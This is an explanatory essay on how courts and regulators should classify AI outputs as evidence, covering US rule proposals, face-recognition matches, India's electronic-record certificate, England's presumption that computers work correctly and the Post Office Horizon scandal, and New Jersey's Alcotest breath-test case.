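# Should AI outputs have their own category of evidence in law and regulation?

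## What a category of evidence does, and why AI outputs are hard to place

The law of evidence governs what a court may consider when it decides what happened, and what a party must do to prove it. Most legal systems divide proof into classes. A signed contract, a speed-gun reading, a doctor's opinion and a bystander's remark must each meet different conditions, which judges and legislators worked out with people, papers and fairly simple machines in mind. AI outputs now appear as proof too, such as a face-recognition match, a program's comparison of two paintings, or an inference about which contacts in a seized phone matter most. These outputs resemble several established classes but fit none of them well, so judges, rule-makers and scholars disagree about which conditions should apply. Regulators face the same difficulty when, for example, a drug company submits a model's prediction to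 support a medicine.

### How courts sort proof

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence*, lawyers conventionally divide evidence into oral evidence (what witnesses say in court), documentary evidence (documents a party produces for the court to inspect) and "real" evidence (other objects, such as a knife from a crime scene). The encyclopedia's *Notes to The Legal Concept of Evidence* mention a fourth class that some writers add for maps, charts, diagrams and models.

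This division sorts proof by the form in which it reaches the court. A finer division, which matters more in practice, sorts proof by what might be wrong with it. Someone may have forged a document, an expert may have used a bad method, or a person quoted second-hand may have lied. In this finer sense, an evidentiary category is a class of proof with set rules for what a party must show before and when it uses that proof.

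A shop robbery supplies examples of the basic terms. A camera above the till films a man taking money, and prosecutors later charge someone.

- **Admissibility** is whether the jury may consider an item at all. A judge will normally refuse to let prosecutors use the defendant's old theft conviction to suggest that he stole again.
- **Weight** is how much an item counts once it is in. The video may be admissible and still so blurred that the jurors make little of it.
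- **Authentication** means showing that an item is what its proponent (the party offering it, as against the opponent) says it is. The shop manager testifies that the recording came from the camera above the till. That testimony does not establish that the camera's clock was right.
- **Foundation** is the wider term for the supporting proof that a party must give first. Before a fingerprint examiner offers an opinion, the prosecutor has to bring out her training and her method.
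- **Hearsay** is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it says is true. If an officer testifies that a neighbor told him "it was the man from number nine", the judge will generally exclude the remark unless an exception applies, because nobody can question the neighbor.

The category also determines how sure the judge must be. Jesse Furman, chair of the committee that drafts changes to the US Federal Rules of Evidence, describes two standards in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). For authentication, the judge asks only whether there is enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the item genuine. For expert testimony, the judge must find it more likely than not that the opinion rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. Lawyers call this the Rule 702 test. Many courts treated its requirements as questions of weight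 for the jury until a 2023 amendment wrote the higher standard into the rule. The committee now proposes writing that standard into Rule 104, the general rule on admissibility, and the public may comment until February 15, 2027, according to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Iowa's *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026).

In simplified form, US federal practice looks like this:

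| Class of proof | What the proponent must show | How firmly | Who answers questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eyewitness account | The witness perceived the events | Enough for a reasonable jury to accept | The witness, under oath |
| Document or recording | It is what the proponent says it is | Enough for a reasonable jury to accept | Whoever vouches for it; nobody, if a written certificate suffices |
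| Result of a process or system | The process produces an accurate result | Enough for a reasonable jury to accept | Whoever describes the process; nobody, if a written certificate suffices |
| Expert opinion | Sufficient data, reliable methods, reliable application | The judge finds it more likely than not | The expert |
| Out-of-court statement | An exception to the hearsay rule applies | The judge finds it more likely than not | Often nobody, since the speaker is absent |

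Disclosure duties also vary by category. A party that calls an expert must generally tell the other side before trial what the expert will say and why, while a party that relies on a certificate for a computer record has to give little more than notice and a chance to inspect the record. A party offering evidence therefore has good reason to argue that it belongs in the category with lighter duties.

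These filters exist in large part because of the jury. Jurors are laypeople who hear a case once and usually give no reasons for their verdict, so common-law judges screen some kinds of proof beforehand, a task called gatekeeping. In much of continental Europe, professional judges, sometimes sitting with lay members, find the facts. They may hear nearly all relevant and lawfully obtained evidence and decide how much weight it deserves, under a principle called free evaluation of evidence. The main check comes afterwards, when a higher court can review their written reasons. Categories matter less for admissibility in such a system, but continental codes still prescribe different procedures for questioning a witness, appointing an expert and reading a document into the record. An objection that would keep a doubtful face match from an American jury may come up in a continental court only in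 the written judgment, where the judges explain why the match did or did not persuade them.

### A name and a score

The robbery case could also involve a face search. A police officer with no technical training loads a frame of the shop video into a face-recognition system, which returns a name and a score of, say, 0.91. The prosecutor wants the jury to see the result. Furman considers a very similar case, in which the witness merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works.

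Such systems usually convert each face into a list of numbers, compare the list for the video frame with the lists for photographs in a database, and rank the photographs by similarity. The score measures how similar two images are, not the probability that the named man is the man in the video or that he robbed the shop. Unless someone has set a minimum score high enough to exclude weak matches, the search will return a best match even when the robber's photograph is not in the database.

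Andrea Roth, who teaches evidence law at Berkeley, told the Berkeley Technology Law Journal how investigators made that mistake with fingerprints. After the 2004 Madrid train bombings, an algorithm produced the ten closest matches in an FBI database. The FBI fixed on one of them, Brandon Mayfield, who had nothing to do with the attack, and everybody seemed to forget that the bomber might not be in the database. Roth also points out that a face match can affect later evidence. Police who have seen the match may run a more suggestive identification procedure with a witness. A jury might then treat the witness's identification as independent support for the match, even though the match helped produce it.

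Four features of the officer's printout pull it toward different categories.

The software's match reads like an opinion. A human examiner who compared the two faces and testified that they matched would have to pass the Rule 702 test, and so would an expert who relied on the software. Furman concedes that Rule 702 does not clearly apply when the officer presents the same conclusion, or when it is submitted on paper with a certificate. The drafters hope to close that gap with a new Rule 707, which would apply the same test to such output.

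The face score also comes from a machine, and courts have long accepted readings from clocks, thermometers and speed guns without much inquiry. The officer seems only to be reading a number off a display. But a thermometer measures one physical quantity against a fixed scale, whereas the face score depends on the training photographs, the quality of the frame and the people in the database. An error in any of these may be, in Furman's words, "buried in the program and difficult to detect".

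The output then sits in a file, which makes it easy to authenticate. The officer can truthfully swear that this is the printout the system produced on Tuesday afternoon. The oath proves that the printout is genuine, but not that the name on it is right. Under the official note to the US rule on certified computer records, an opponent can still object that certified output is unreliable.

Finally, it has no author whom anyone can question. "This is the man" is an assertion, and the hearsay rule would apply if the neighbor had made it. In the Berkeley Technology Law Journal interview, Roth calls it incoherent to treat machine output as hearsay, because the rule exists to bring the speaker into court to take an oath and face cross-examination, which does little to expose a machine's errors. Some courts have answered that the programmer can testify instead. Roth thinks this is plainly inadequate,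 because a programmer can describe the program in broad terms but cannot say how it would respond to a hypothetical input or a stress test. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors violate a defendant's right to confront witnesses when their expert relays an absent laboratory analyst's testimonial statements to the jury, but in the robbery case there is no analyst for the defendant to confront.

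The right category can change even within a single product. At the committee's May 2026 meeting, whose minutes accompany Furman's report, the federal defender Nicole Owens distinguished two uses of Cellebrite, which police use to extract data from phones. A mirror copy of a phone may need no expert. If an AI tool then looks for patterns in the copy or infers who is close to whom, Owens argued, the result is an opinion and courts should test it as one. The Justice Department's representative worried about the many technologies already used in court that combine AI with something else. The draft rule borrows a statutory definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. Roth would rather leave "AI" out and ask where the information came from and what process generated it. That seems the sounder way to sort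 evidence, because the jury would have the same difficulty with the face match whatever the engineers called the software.

### Suspected fakes are a different problem

Everyone in the robbery case accepts that a computer produced the name and the score, and the parties are arguing about whether this acknowledged AI output is correct. If the defendant instead said that someone had generated the shop video with AI, they would be arguing about authentication, which is whether the video is what the prosecutor says it is. Both problems can arise in one exhibit, as when the officer sharpens the frame with AI software before running the search, but they call for different proof. Validation studies, which test a system on cases with known answers, can help the court assess the face match, while the camera's storage card and the people who handled it can help establish whether the video is authentic.

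Furman's committee has a working draft of a new Rule 901(c) for suspected fakes. A party alleging that generative AI fabricated an item would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find fabrication. The party offering the item would then have to show the judge that it is more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than the usual one for authentication.

The committee has kept the draft in reserve, partly because only 15 of the 931 federal judges who responded to a survey had encountered a deepfake challenge. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI and Meta had warned of difficulties ahead for US courts. The prospects for any rule still look uncertain, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the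 AI project. Canadian judges have guidance but no new rule. The guidance covers both fakes that a party presents as genuine and genuine recordings that a party calls fake. It relies on existing tools such as authentication, chain of custody and cross-examination, as the lawyer Kyla Lee explains in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (2026).

### Six answers, and what to ask of them

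The category chosen for acknowledged AI output also affects whether companies have a reason to test their systems. If the officer's word that the printout is genuine is enough, the company that sells the software gains nothing in court by letting outsiders test it. But if prosecutors must show how often the system errs on blurred footage shot from above, a company with police customers has a reason to find out.

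A system is *inspectable* if outsiders can examine it through its code, data, logs or test access. In the robbery case, a defense expert with such access could test the same version of the software on other photographs. Access also mattered in *People v. Hillary*, a New York murder prosecution discussed in Roth's interview. Two programs for interpreting mixed DNA, STRmix and TrueAllele, reached opposite conclusions from the same sample. One company called the other's program unreliable, and the other blamed the parameters and assumptions fed into the software. No court could tell who was right without those settings, and if only one program had been used, nobody would have known that the other disagreed.

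A system is *contestable* if the person affected has a practical way to challenge a particular output. The man whose name came up in the police search needs to know that it took place, who else was on the list, and how to get help challenging the result. Inspection by researchers will not give him this if the police never disclose the search. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from Lawyers for Civil Justice, a US group that speaks for corporate defendants, raises the related question of whether admitted AI output can be meaningfully tested at trial without an expert to cross-examine.

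The *stated function* of an AI system is the task and conditions for which its developer says it works. For example, a vendor might offer face search to give detectives leads from well-lit, front-facing photographs. An officer who searches with a grainy frame from a ceiling camera is using the system outside its stated function, and so is a prosecutor who offers the result as proof of identity. Accuracy figures for the advertised use are then a poor guide to the system's reliability in court. If a rule ignores this difference, the developer has little reason to state the function precisely.

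There are six main positions on where an output like the officer's belongs, and they differ in what they do for these properties:

1. **Document or record:** the printout comes in once someone shows that it is genuine.
2. **Instrument reading:** the court takes the system to have worked properly unless the opponent gives a reason for doubt.
3. **Expert opinion:** the proponent must prove sufficient data, reliable methods and reliable application, as for a human examiner.
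4. **Out-of-court statement:** the output counts as an assertion, and someone must answer for it.
5. **A new category:** legislators or rule-makers write tests specifically for machines.
6. **Existing rules unchanged:** judges apply whichever present rule fits the case before them.

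## AI output as a document or record

An AI output is usually a stored file by the time it matters in a court case. The face match from the shop robbery sits in a police database with a time, a user name and a score, much as a card payment sits in a bank's. Courts receive such records every day, mostly without argument, and this is the starting point of the case for treating AI output the same way. A written certificate costs little and spares a technician a day at court. It addresses the doubts lawyers most often have about a computer file, which are where it came from and whether anyone has altered it. An opponent who doubts the content can still challenge it in front of the jury.

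The volume of digital evidence strengthens the argument for treating AI output as an ordinary record. Phone downloads, payment histories and camera footage are used even in minor prosecutions, and trials would slow badly if each item needed an expert. In May 2026 the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes procedure for the English criminal courts, discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer worked correctly (*Minutes*, 2026). Treating AI output this way also spares judges from deciding which software counts as AI, which the American drafters have found difficult.

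### The American route

In a US federal court, a party offering a computer record has to authenticate it and get past the hearsay rule. Among the ways to authenticate listed in Rule 901, the one made for machines is Rule 901(b)(9), which covers "evidence describing a process or system and showing that it produces an accurate result". For the face search, a witness would describe how the software arrives at a match and give some reason to think its matches are accurate. Since 2017, Rule 902(13) has allowed a written certificate from a qualified person to replace that witness. Rule 902(14) also allows certification for copies of data, where the certifier usually relies on a hash value, a short string computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file.

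Lawyers often answer a hearsay objection with the business-records exception in Rule 803(6). It admits a record that an organization made at or near the time of the event, from someone with knowledge, as a regular practice, unless the opponent shows that the source or method is untrustworthy. The rationale is that businesses depend on their own records and so have reason to keep them accurate. The exception is a poor fit for a police face search. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to treat a railroad's accident report as a business record because the railroad had made it mainly for litigation. Prosecutors may not need the exception anyway. The federal rules define hearsay as a statement by a person, so a judge may decide that a machine's output is not hearsay at all. Of the hearsay and authentication requirements, only authentication would then remain.

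Rule 901(b)(9) covers accuracy, but the proponent has to meet only the low standard for authentication, and the rule does not require a validation study or an error rate. A proponent who would struggle to show even that much can use another method listed in Rule 901(b). Under Rule 901(b)(1), a witness with knowledge can testify that the item is what it is claimed to be, as the officer could for the printout.

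Litigants do seem to avoid the accuracy requirement. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a 2026 Texas Law Review online essay, reports that a search of Westlaw and Lexis from January 1, 2020 to April 1, 2026 found only nineteen federal opinions that discuss the rule, twelve civil and seven criminal. The proponent had used the rule in two. In the other seventeen, the judge or the opponent raised it, and in ten of those the judge still found the evidence admissible or potentially admissible. Thirteen of the nineteen opinions mention testimony from a witness with knowledge as an alternative.

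Some judges take the accuracy wording seriously. In *Magee v. Noe* (2023), a Mississippi federal court refused to treat data from a UPS truck as self-authenticating because the certificates did not address the accuracy of the system that produced the data. A New York federal court suggested in 2021 that a party would need an expert report to authenticate an algorithm's output, but not the underlying data. But in *United States v. Gafford* (2025), the Eighth Circuit accepted testimony about an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, from a witness who had used it to follow missing mail and did not know how it worked internally.

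Only one of the nineteen cases involved AI. In *United States v. Gogic* (2025), prosecutors offered spreadsheets of encrypted messages that someone had allegedly decrypted and organized with AI, together with a certificate of authenticity. The judge declined to admit them as a class, writing that the certificate did "nothing to establish the origins or reliability of" the information. Federal prosecutors had thus tried something close to what a submission to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) for its January hearing called improbable a few months later, which was offering AI output on a lay witness or a certificate alone.

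The study covers only nineteen opinions, all from disputes that a judge wrote about. When nobody contests a certificate, there is normally no opinion, so the study cannot show how often AI output already reaches juries as an ordinary record, which is probably the more important number.

The evidence scholar Edward Imwinkelried wants to repeal Rule 901(b)(9) because he thinks reliability has no place in a rule about authenticity. The federal committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, agrees that the wording is misplaced but worries about what would happen to evidence from electric scales and blood pressure machines. The Texas essay supports keeping the rule for now, for a different reason. The first published draft of Rule 707 applied to all "machine-generated evidence", but the 2026 revision applies only to the products of AI. Ordinary software would therefore still depend on Rule 901(b)(9) for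 whatever accuracy check it gets. If officials shelve the draft, as Law360 suggests they may, AI output will also continue to depend on Rule 901(b)(9).

### India's certificate

India has written the document view into statute. The Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam, which replaced the Indian Evidence Act of 1872, took effect on July 1, 2024, according to Legal Service India's *Admissibility of Electronic Records*. Under section 63(1), as LawX's *Section 63 of Bhartiya Sakshya Adhiniyam 2023* reproduces it, computer output "shall be deemed to be also a document" if it meets the section's conditions. (China, by contrast, lists electronic data as a class of its own.)

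The party producing the record proves those conditions with a two-part certificate. In Part A, the party identifies the record and gives its hash value, and an expert signs Part B. LiveLaw's *How To Fulfill Requirements Of Admissibility Of Electronic Evidence* lists what the certificate must state, including how the computer produced the record, whether it was operating properly, and the period of any outage.

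In *Pune Bar Association v Union of India* (2026), a lawyers' association asked the Supreme Court of India to strike down the certificate as too great a burden on ordinary litigants. Three judges refused. They noted that AI and deepfakes had increased doubts about electronic records. They called the hash value an "electronic fingerprint" that secures authenticity and integrity, and said the expert's signature adds another layer of authenticity. They did not describe either as a check on whether the record's content is true.

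The judges also left open who counts as an expert. The Madras High Court had held that only examiners whom the government has formally notified may sign Part B, and there are only a handful of these. The Supreme Court of India said that this holding does not bind other courts and that a person with proven skill in computer science and cyber forensics might qualify. Legal Service India's *Who Can Certify Digital Evidence?* points out that a spouse who wants to show a family court some WhatsApp messages now needs an expert's signature. A certificate costs her much more than it costs a bank or a police force, which produce them in bulk.

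Mayank Khichar argues, more fundamentally, in *The Evolving Enigma* that the Act assumes digital evidence becomes reliable once someone has verified a hash and two people have signed a form. The officer's face match shows the problem with that assumption. The hash would prove that nobody had altered the printout since someone computed it. The certifier could also truthfully state that the computer was operating properly, because the search is designed to return the closest face in the database even if the robber isn't in it. An ordinary computer record is usually wrong because something broke or someone typed the wrong figure, but a statistical system makes some mistakes even when it is working properly, and the certificate has no place to record how often that happens.

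### Section 69 and its repeal

England once had a rule rather like India's. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 barred prosecutors and defendants from relying on a computer-produced statement unless they showed that nobody had used the computer improperly, that it was operating properly at all material times, and that any faults had not affected the output. Baroness Chakrabarti summarized these conditions in the House of Lords in February 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

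Section 69 was less demanding than it sounds. In *R v Shephard* (1993), a shoplifting appeal, the House of Lords held that a store detective familiar with the tills could give the necessary evidence, and that prosecutors did not need a computer expert. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section in 1997. It thought most computer errors were either obvious or came from bad data entry, which the section did nothing about. It also expected that as systems grew more complex, it would become harder to find anyone able to vouch for them. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and the repeal took effect in 2000.

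An older common-law presumption about mechanical instruments then applied to computers. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes it as a presumption that the computer "was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary". The prosecutor no longer had to prove that the computer was working correctly unless the defendant first produced a reason to doubt it.

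The repeal came just as the Post Office was installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most of these branches, and their contracts made them responsible for missing money. Faults in Horizon made some accounts show shortfalls that had never occurred. The Post Office demanded repayment. It also brought private prosecutions, as anyone in England can, against sub-postmasters for theft, fraud and false accounting, with Horizon's figures as its main evidence.

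Dillon's *Government considers ending 'computer is right' rule following Horizon scandal* reports that over 900 people were caught up in wrongful cases. The Post Office brought about 700 of these prosecutions itself, and public prosecutors brought others. The total may still grow. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) prosecuted about 100 more sub-postmasters over benefit payments with the Post Office's support, and reviews of those cases were behind schedule in July 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

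### What it took to rebut the presumption

Defenders of the presumption reply that it can always be rebutted. The Expert Witness Institute's notice *Call for evidence use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* explains that once a defendant shows that the software may not have been working correctly, the party relying on it must prove that it was. On this view, the law was adequate but disclosure failed. English prosecutors must hand over material that could help the defense, and in 2021 the Court of Appeal found that the Post Office had not done so.

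Seema Misra's case shows how the two failures made each other worse. Misra ran a branch in Surrey and went on trial in 2010 for stealing money that Horizon recorded as missing. Her lawyers did what the presumption requires and hired a computing expert, who repeatedly asked for Fujitsu's data and fault records but received only part of what he wanted. A Fujitsu engineer gave evidence for the prosecution. The jury convicted Misra, and the judge sentenced her to fifteen months in prison while she was pregnant. She had needed a reason to doubt Horizon to get the fault records, which contained the best reasons to doubt it. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* notes that defendants in general are unlikely to have the necessary evidence without access to the computer system.

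A civil action by about 550 sub-postmasters, whose lawyers were paid by a commercial funder, finally rebutted the presumption. The court ordered disclosure, and experts on both sides worked through thousands of entries in Fujitsu's log of known errors, which the Post Office had at first resisted handing over. In December 2019, nearly twenty years after the first prosecutions, Mr Justice Fraser found that Horizon contained many bugs and that the version in use until 2010 had not been remotely robust. The Post Office had settled a few days earlier for £57.75 million, and legal and funding costs took about £46 million of that. Lord Beamish told the Lords in the March 2026 debate on Parallel Parliament that the Post Office had spent over £100 million of public money defending Horizon.

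The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute in 2024. The presumption can therefore be rebutted, but doing so took a group of hundreds, a court order and more money than any single branch manager could have raised. Misra went to prison even though she had an expert and a specific line of inquiry, which is more than most defendants have.

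AI makes rebuttal harder in one respect. Horizon's critics could look for bugs, but face search software can return a false match while working normally. The man whom the face search named would still have to show that the software "may not have been functioning correctly," and the vendor or the police hold the figures on how often false matches occur. PROBabLE Futures, a British academic project on probabilistic AI in criminal justice, told the Ministry of Justice that the burden of proving reliability should therefore move to developers and prosecutors, and that prosecutors should treat a system's known errors as evidence that may help the defense.

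### What the government has done since

The Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on January 21, 2025, and closed it that April. Computer Weekly reported that Sarah Sackman, then a justice minister, said a "no questions asked" acceptance of digital evidence could devastate lives. Peers who had been pressing for a change in the law were unimpressed, and one called the exercise "a backward step" in the debate on Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*.

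The ministry wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates, including AI output, but not evidence that a device merely captures or records. The distinction is sensible for a doorbell camera, but it would have needed careful drafting to help the sub-postmasters, because Horizon both recorded each sale at the counter and calculated what the till should contain. Fraser found faults that could corrupt the records as well as the totals.

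A year later Chakrabarti and others tried to put section 69 back by amending the Victims and Courts Bill. The law reform charity JUSTICE supported them, and its *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) briefing cites both Horizon and AI. Chakrabarti withdrew that amendment and returned in March with a milder version. It would have abolished the presumption, but a court could still have admitted computer evidence that nobody challenged, or that nobody could reasonably challenge. If there was a real dispute, the judge would have had to be reasonably satisfied that the evidence was reliable.

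That version answers most of the worry about clogged courts, since few defendants dispute the time on a card payment. In the debate recorded on Parallel Parliament, Lord Arbuthnot answered the same worry by reading out part of a letter the minister, Baroness Levitt, had sent him comparing other countries. According to the letter, French courts require proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, German courts rely on systems that have passed formal test protocols, and India has its certificate. Arbuthnot observed that these countries' criminal processes "have not ground to a halt". The comparison is fair but limited, since the Indian certificate mostly shows that nobody has tampered with a record.

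Chakrabarti withdrew this amendment too. After meeting the minister, Arbuthnot believed that she would act through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead, and he complained that this would leave the "absurdity" of the presumption in place. On May 1 the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee approved draft changes for ministers to discuss with the peers. The drafts aim to make lawyers comply with two existing sections of the Criminal Justice Act 2003. Section 117 covers business documents. Section 129 requires a party whose computer output depends on information supplied by a person to prove that the information was accurate. Neither section requires a prosecutor to show that the software itself worked, and section 129 expressly preserves the presumption that a mechanical device was properly set.

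The next set of rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, which the committee made on June 29, does not include even these modest changes and leaves the hearsay rules as they were. The presumption was still the law eighteen months after the call for evidence opened.

### What the record view rewards

Treating AI output as a record usefully encourages developers to log how their systems produce it. Whoever signs the certificate has to describe that process, which is easy if the software stores the input image, its own version number, the settings and the full list of candidates. If a product keeps none of these, its output may be treated like the spreadsheets in *Gogic*. The logs also make a system easier to inspect, since they preserve the kind of settings that were disputed in the Hillary murder case.

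Treating AI output as a record gives vendors an incentive to keep records, but not to make their systems more accurate. The certificate looks the same whether a face-search system names the wrong person once in fifty searches or once in five thousand, so the vendor gains nothing in court from the improvement. The certifier also has no duty to say whether the search fell within the system's stated function.

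Adding a presumption of correct operation makes matters worse, because a supplier can then benefit from not disclosing faults. Fraser's judgment quotes notes of a 2010 meeting between Post Office and Fujitsu staff, held the same autumn as Misra's trial, about a bug that had put the accounts of some sixty branches out of balance. The notes list the risks of telling branches about the bug, including the effect on legal cases in which branches were disputing Horizon's figures. The presumption was not the only motive, since the notes also mention loss of confidence in the system, and both organizations had a large contract and a reputation to protect. But the people at the meeting understood that each unpublished fault gave a court one fewer reason to doubt the computer.

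The usual argument for trusting business records, that a business relies on them and so has reason to keep them accurate, also looks weak here. The Post Office relied on Horizon every day, but when the figures were wrong its contracts passed the loss to the sub-postmaster, so it had little financial reason to find out why. A police force using face search is in a similar position, because a bad lead wastes some of its time but does far more harm to the person the software named.

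Bringing back section 69 might not have been enough. Before Horizon, some Post Office branches used an accounting program called Capture, which Beamish says was also faulty. Fewer than thirty people are seeking to clear their names over it, and in March 2026 the Post Office was opposing the first appeal. Capture dates from the 1990s, when section 69 still required proof that a computer was working properly. If the courts overturn those convictions, that requirement will have failed to prevent them.

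In the Horizon litigation, Fujitsu employees went on using the section 69 formula in their witness statements long after Parliament had repealed it, assuring courts that the system had been operating properly at all material times or that any fault had made no difference. Fraser found that one witness in the 2019 trial had taken this assurance from a company template. Signing such a statement takes little effort, which was supposed to be the attraction of certificates. In March 2026, Baroness Kidron asked the minister how someone harmed by a glitch could make their case "without having proper access to the system". A duty to attach the list of known faults and the error rates to the certificate would partly answer her question, but the supplier would have a reason to keep that list honestly only if leaving a fault off it carried a penalty.

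## AI output as an instrument reading

The presumption that failed the sub-postmasters began as a sensible rule about simple machines such as speedometers and traffic lights. The best argument for treating AI output as an instrument reading depends on keeping this rule and also requiring outside testing, which nobody imposed on Horizon.

A thermometer makes no statements and has no memory that could fail or reason to lie, so cross-examining it would be pointless. It can still be wrong if it is badly calibrated, worn out or in the wrong place, but comparing it with a thermometer of known accuracy will reveal most of these faults. If AI output is like an instrument reading, a court should ask about calibration and upkeep. For the face match from the shop robbery, the equivalent of calibration would be a validation study, which would tell a jury more than a programmer's testimony could. Requiring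 such a study already demands more of the party offering the evidence than requiring a certificate does.

### Why a machine's output is not hearsay

Several US federal appeals courts have accepted part of this argument. They have held that a machine's output is not covered by the hearsay rule or by a criminal defendant's right to confront witnesses, because no person has made a statement.

In *United States v. Washington* (2007), prosecutors charged a man with driving on a federal road under the influence of alcohol and the drug PCP. Technicians had run his blood through a chromatograph, an instrument that separates and identifies chemicals, but only the head of the laboratory testified. The Fourth Circuit held that the technicians had made no statement for the defendant to challenge, because the readings came from the machine. It treated whether the machine was working properly as a matter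 of authentication. A dissenting judge regarded the results as the technicians' own statements. He had a point, since a technician who mixes up two tubes can attribute an accurate reading to the wrong person.

The Eleventh Circuit reached the same result in *United States v. Lamons* (2008), which involved billing data that Sprint's equipment had collected on bomb threats phoned to an airline. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the defendant said that border agents had arrested him on the Mexican side of the line. Prosecutors answered with a Google Earth image on which a digital tack, labeled with GPS coordinates, marked a spot in the United States. The Ninth Circuit accepted that the tack asserted that the coordinates lay at that spot, but the program had placed it automatically, so no person had made the assertion. The court said that a tack placed and labeled by hand would have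 been classic hearsay.

These courts did not hold that machines are reliable. They left that matter to authentication, which would be a reasonable division of labor if litigants made more use of Rule 901(b)(9). (Some scholars would rather treat the machine as a kind of witness whose credibility the other side may attack.)

In *Malia LLC v. State Farm*, a Tennessee case from July 2025, a federal judge applied this reasoning to a report from a system that used AI. The insurer had asked the court to rule in its favor without a trial, relying in part on the report, which described wind at the insured property. According to internetcases' *Can generative AI turn hearsay into admissible evidence?*, the system combined storm models, AI, radar data and real-world observations. The policyholder objected that the report was hearsay. The judge disagreed, describing its content as raw data and citing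 a "consensus among the circuit courts" that machine-generated data cannot be hearsay. The precedent he cited, *Lyngaas v. Curaden AG* (2021), concerned a log of fax transmissions, a much simpler kind of record.

The ruling on hearsay is probably right, at least for the parts of the report that no person wrote. But "raw data" is a poor description of the wind report. A fax log lists events in the fax system itself, while the wind report estimated what had happened at an address from measurements taken elsewhere and a model of how storms behave. If the "observations" included reports from people, those reports are still people's statements after software processes them. As internetcases argues, a court should look at how much of an output merely repackages what someone told the system.

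### A breath test under examination

Breath-test readings involve a fair amount of interpretation, although a post on the Pace Haub Advocacy blog lists them among the uncontroversial kinds of machine evidence on the ground that they involve none. A breath tester measures alcohol in the breath and converts the figure into a blood level with an assumed ratio of 2,100 to 1, which understates the true level for most people and overstates it for a few. Software also determines which readings count.

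The New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008) contains one of the most thorough examinations of such software by any court. Twenty people charged with drunk driving challenged the Alcotest 7110, made by Draeger, and the court appointed a retired judge as special master. Draeger refused to hand over the source code, the human-readable text of the program. The special master concluded that he could count this refusal against the machine, but after four months of testimony he found it generally reliable. Draeger then asked to join the case, and the court sent the case back to the special master so that the defendants could study the code. Each side hired a software firm, the firms disagreed, and the special master heard ten more days of evidence.

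The proceedings brought out these features of the program:

| Feature | Effect | Court's response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A doubled tolerance, the permitted gap between readings | The machine accepted tests that called for another breath sample | Restore the old tolerance and recheck pending cases |
| A buffer overflow, in which the program tries to store more values than it has room for | After three breath samples, the machine could miss the lowest reading and report a higher one | Correct the code and recalculate past results |
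| An adjustment for an aging fuel cell | One of the two measurements could rise by up to a quarter of the gap between them | Keep it, but recalibrate every six months instead of every year |
| Disabled detection of catastrophic errors | The machine would probably freeze | Switch detection back on |
| Extra weight for the later part of a breath | The result reflects air from deep in the lungs | Keep it |

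The tolerance deserves a closer look, because it mattered to the most defendants. The Alcotest measures each breath in two ways, by infrared light and by a chemical reaction in the fuel cell, so two breaths produce four readings. Let m be their average. The court required every reading to lie between two limits:

- the lower limit is the smaller of 0.95m and m − 0.005;
- the upper limit is the larger of 1.05m and m + 0.005.

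In one of the court's examples, the four readings are 0.089, 0.080, 0.091 and 0.084. Their average is 0.086 and the allowed range is 0.081 to 0.091, so the reading of 0.080 falls outside it. The result is therefore inadmissible as proof that the driver was over the limit, even though no reading is below the legal limit of 0.08, because readings that far apart give reason to doubt that the machine is measuring properly. The software version then in use would have accepted the test. A state scientist had wanted fewer third samples, and they almost disappeared after the software change.

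The code review had mixed results. The defendants' expert said he had found thousands of errors, most of which the court dismissed as matters of programming style. Draeger's own expert identified the buffer overflow. Neither side's reviewers noticed the fuel-cell adjustment, and the defendants learned of it only when a Draeger programmer, Brian Shaffer, described it near the end of his testimony. The adjustment undercut Draeger's advertising, which had promised two independent measurements. The court decided to trust the machine anyway, relying heavily on black-box tests in which the machine had correctly measured solutions of known strength. Disclosing the code was still worthwhile, because it led to the hearing at which Shaffer had to explain his program. But two teams with full access missed a step that altered results, which should caution anyone who expects an expert to determine a large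 AI model's behavior from its code.

Several of the court's orders would suit AI systems. Each printout must show the software version that produced it. Only the manufacturer may change the code, and the state must give detailed public notice of changes. Prosecutors must hand over twelve calibration and maintenance documents in every case, the operator must be available to testify, and Draeger must offer training to defense lawyers. The court called the printout "a statement of a machine" and held that it did not trigger the right to confront witnesses, but imposed these safeguards on due process grounds.

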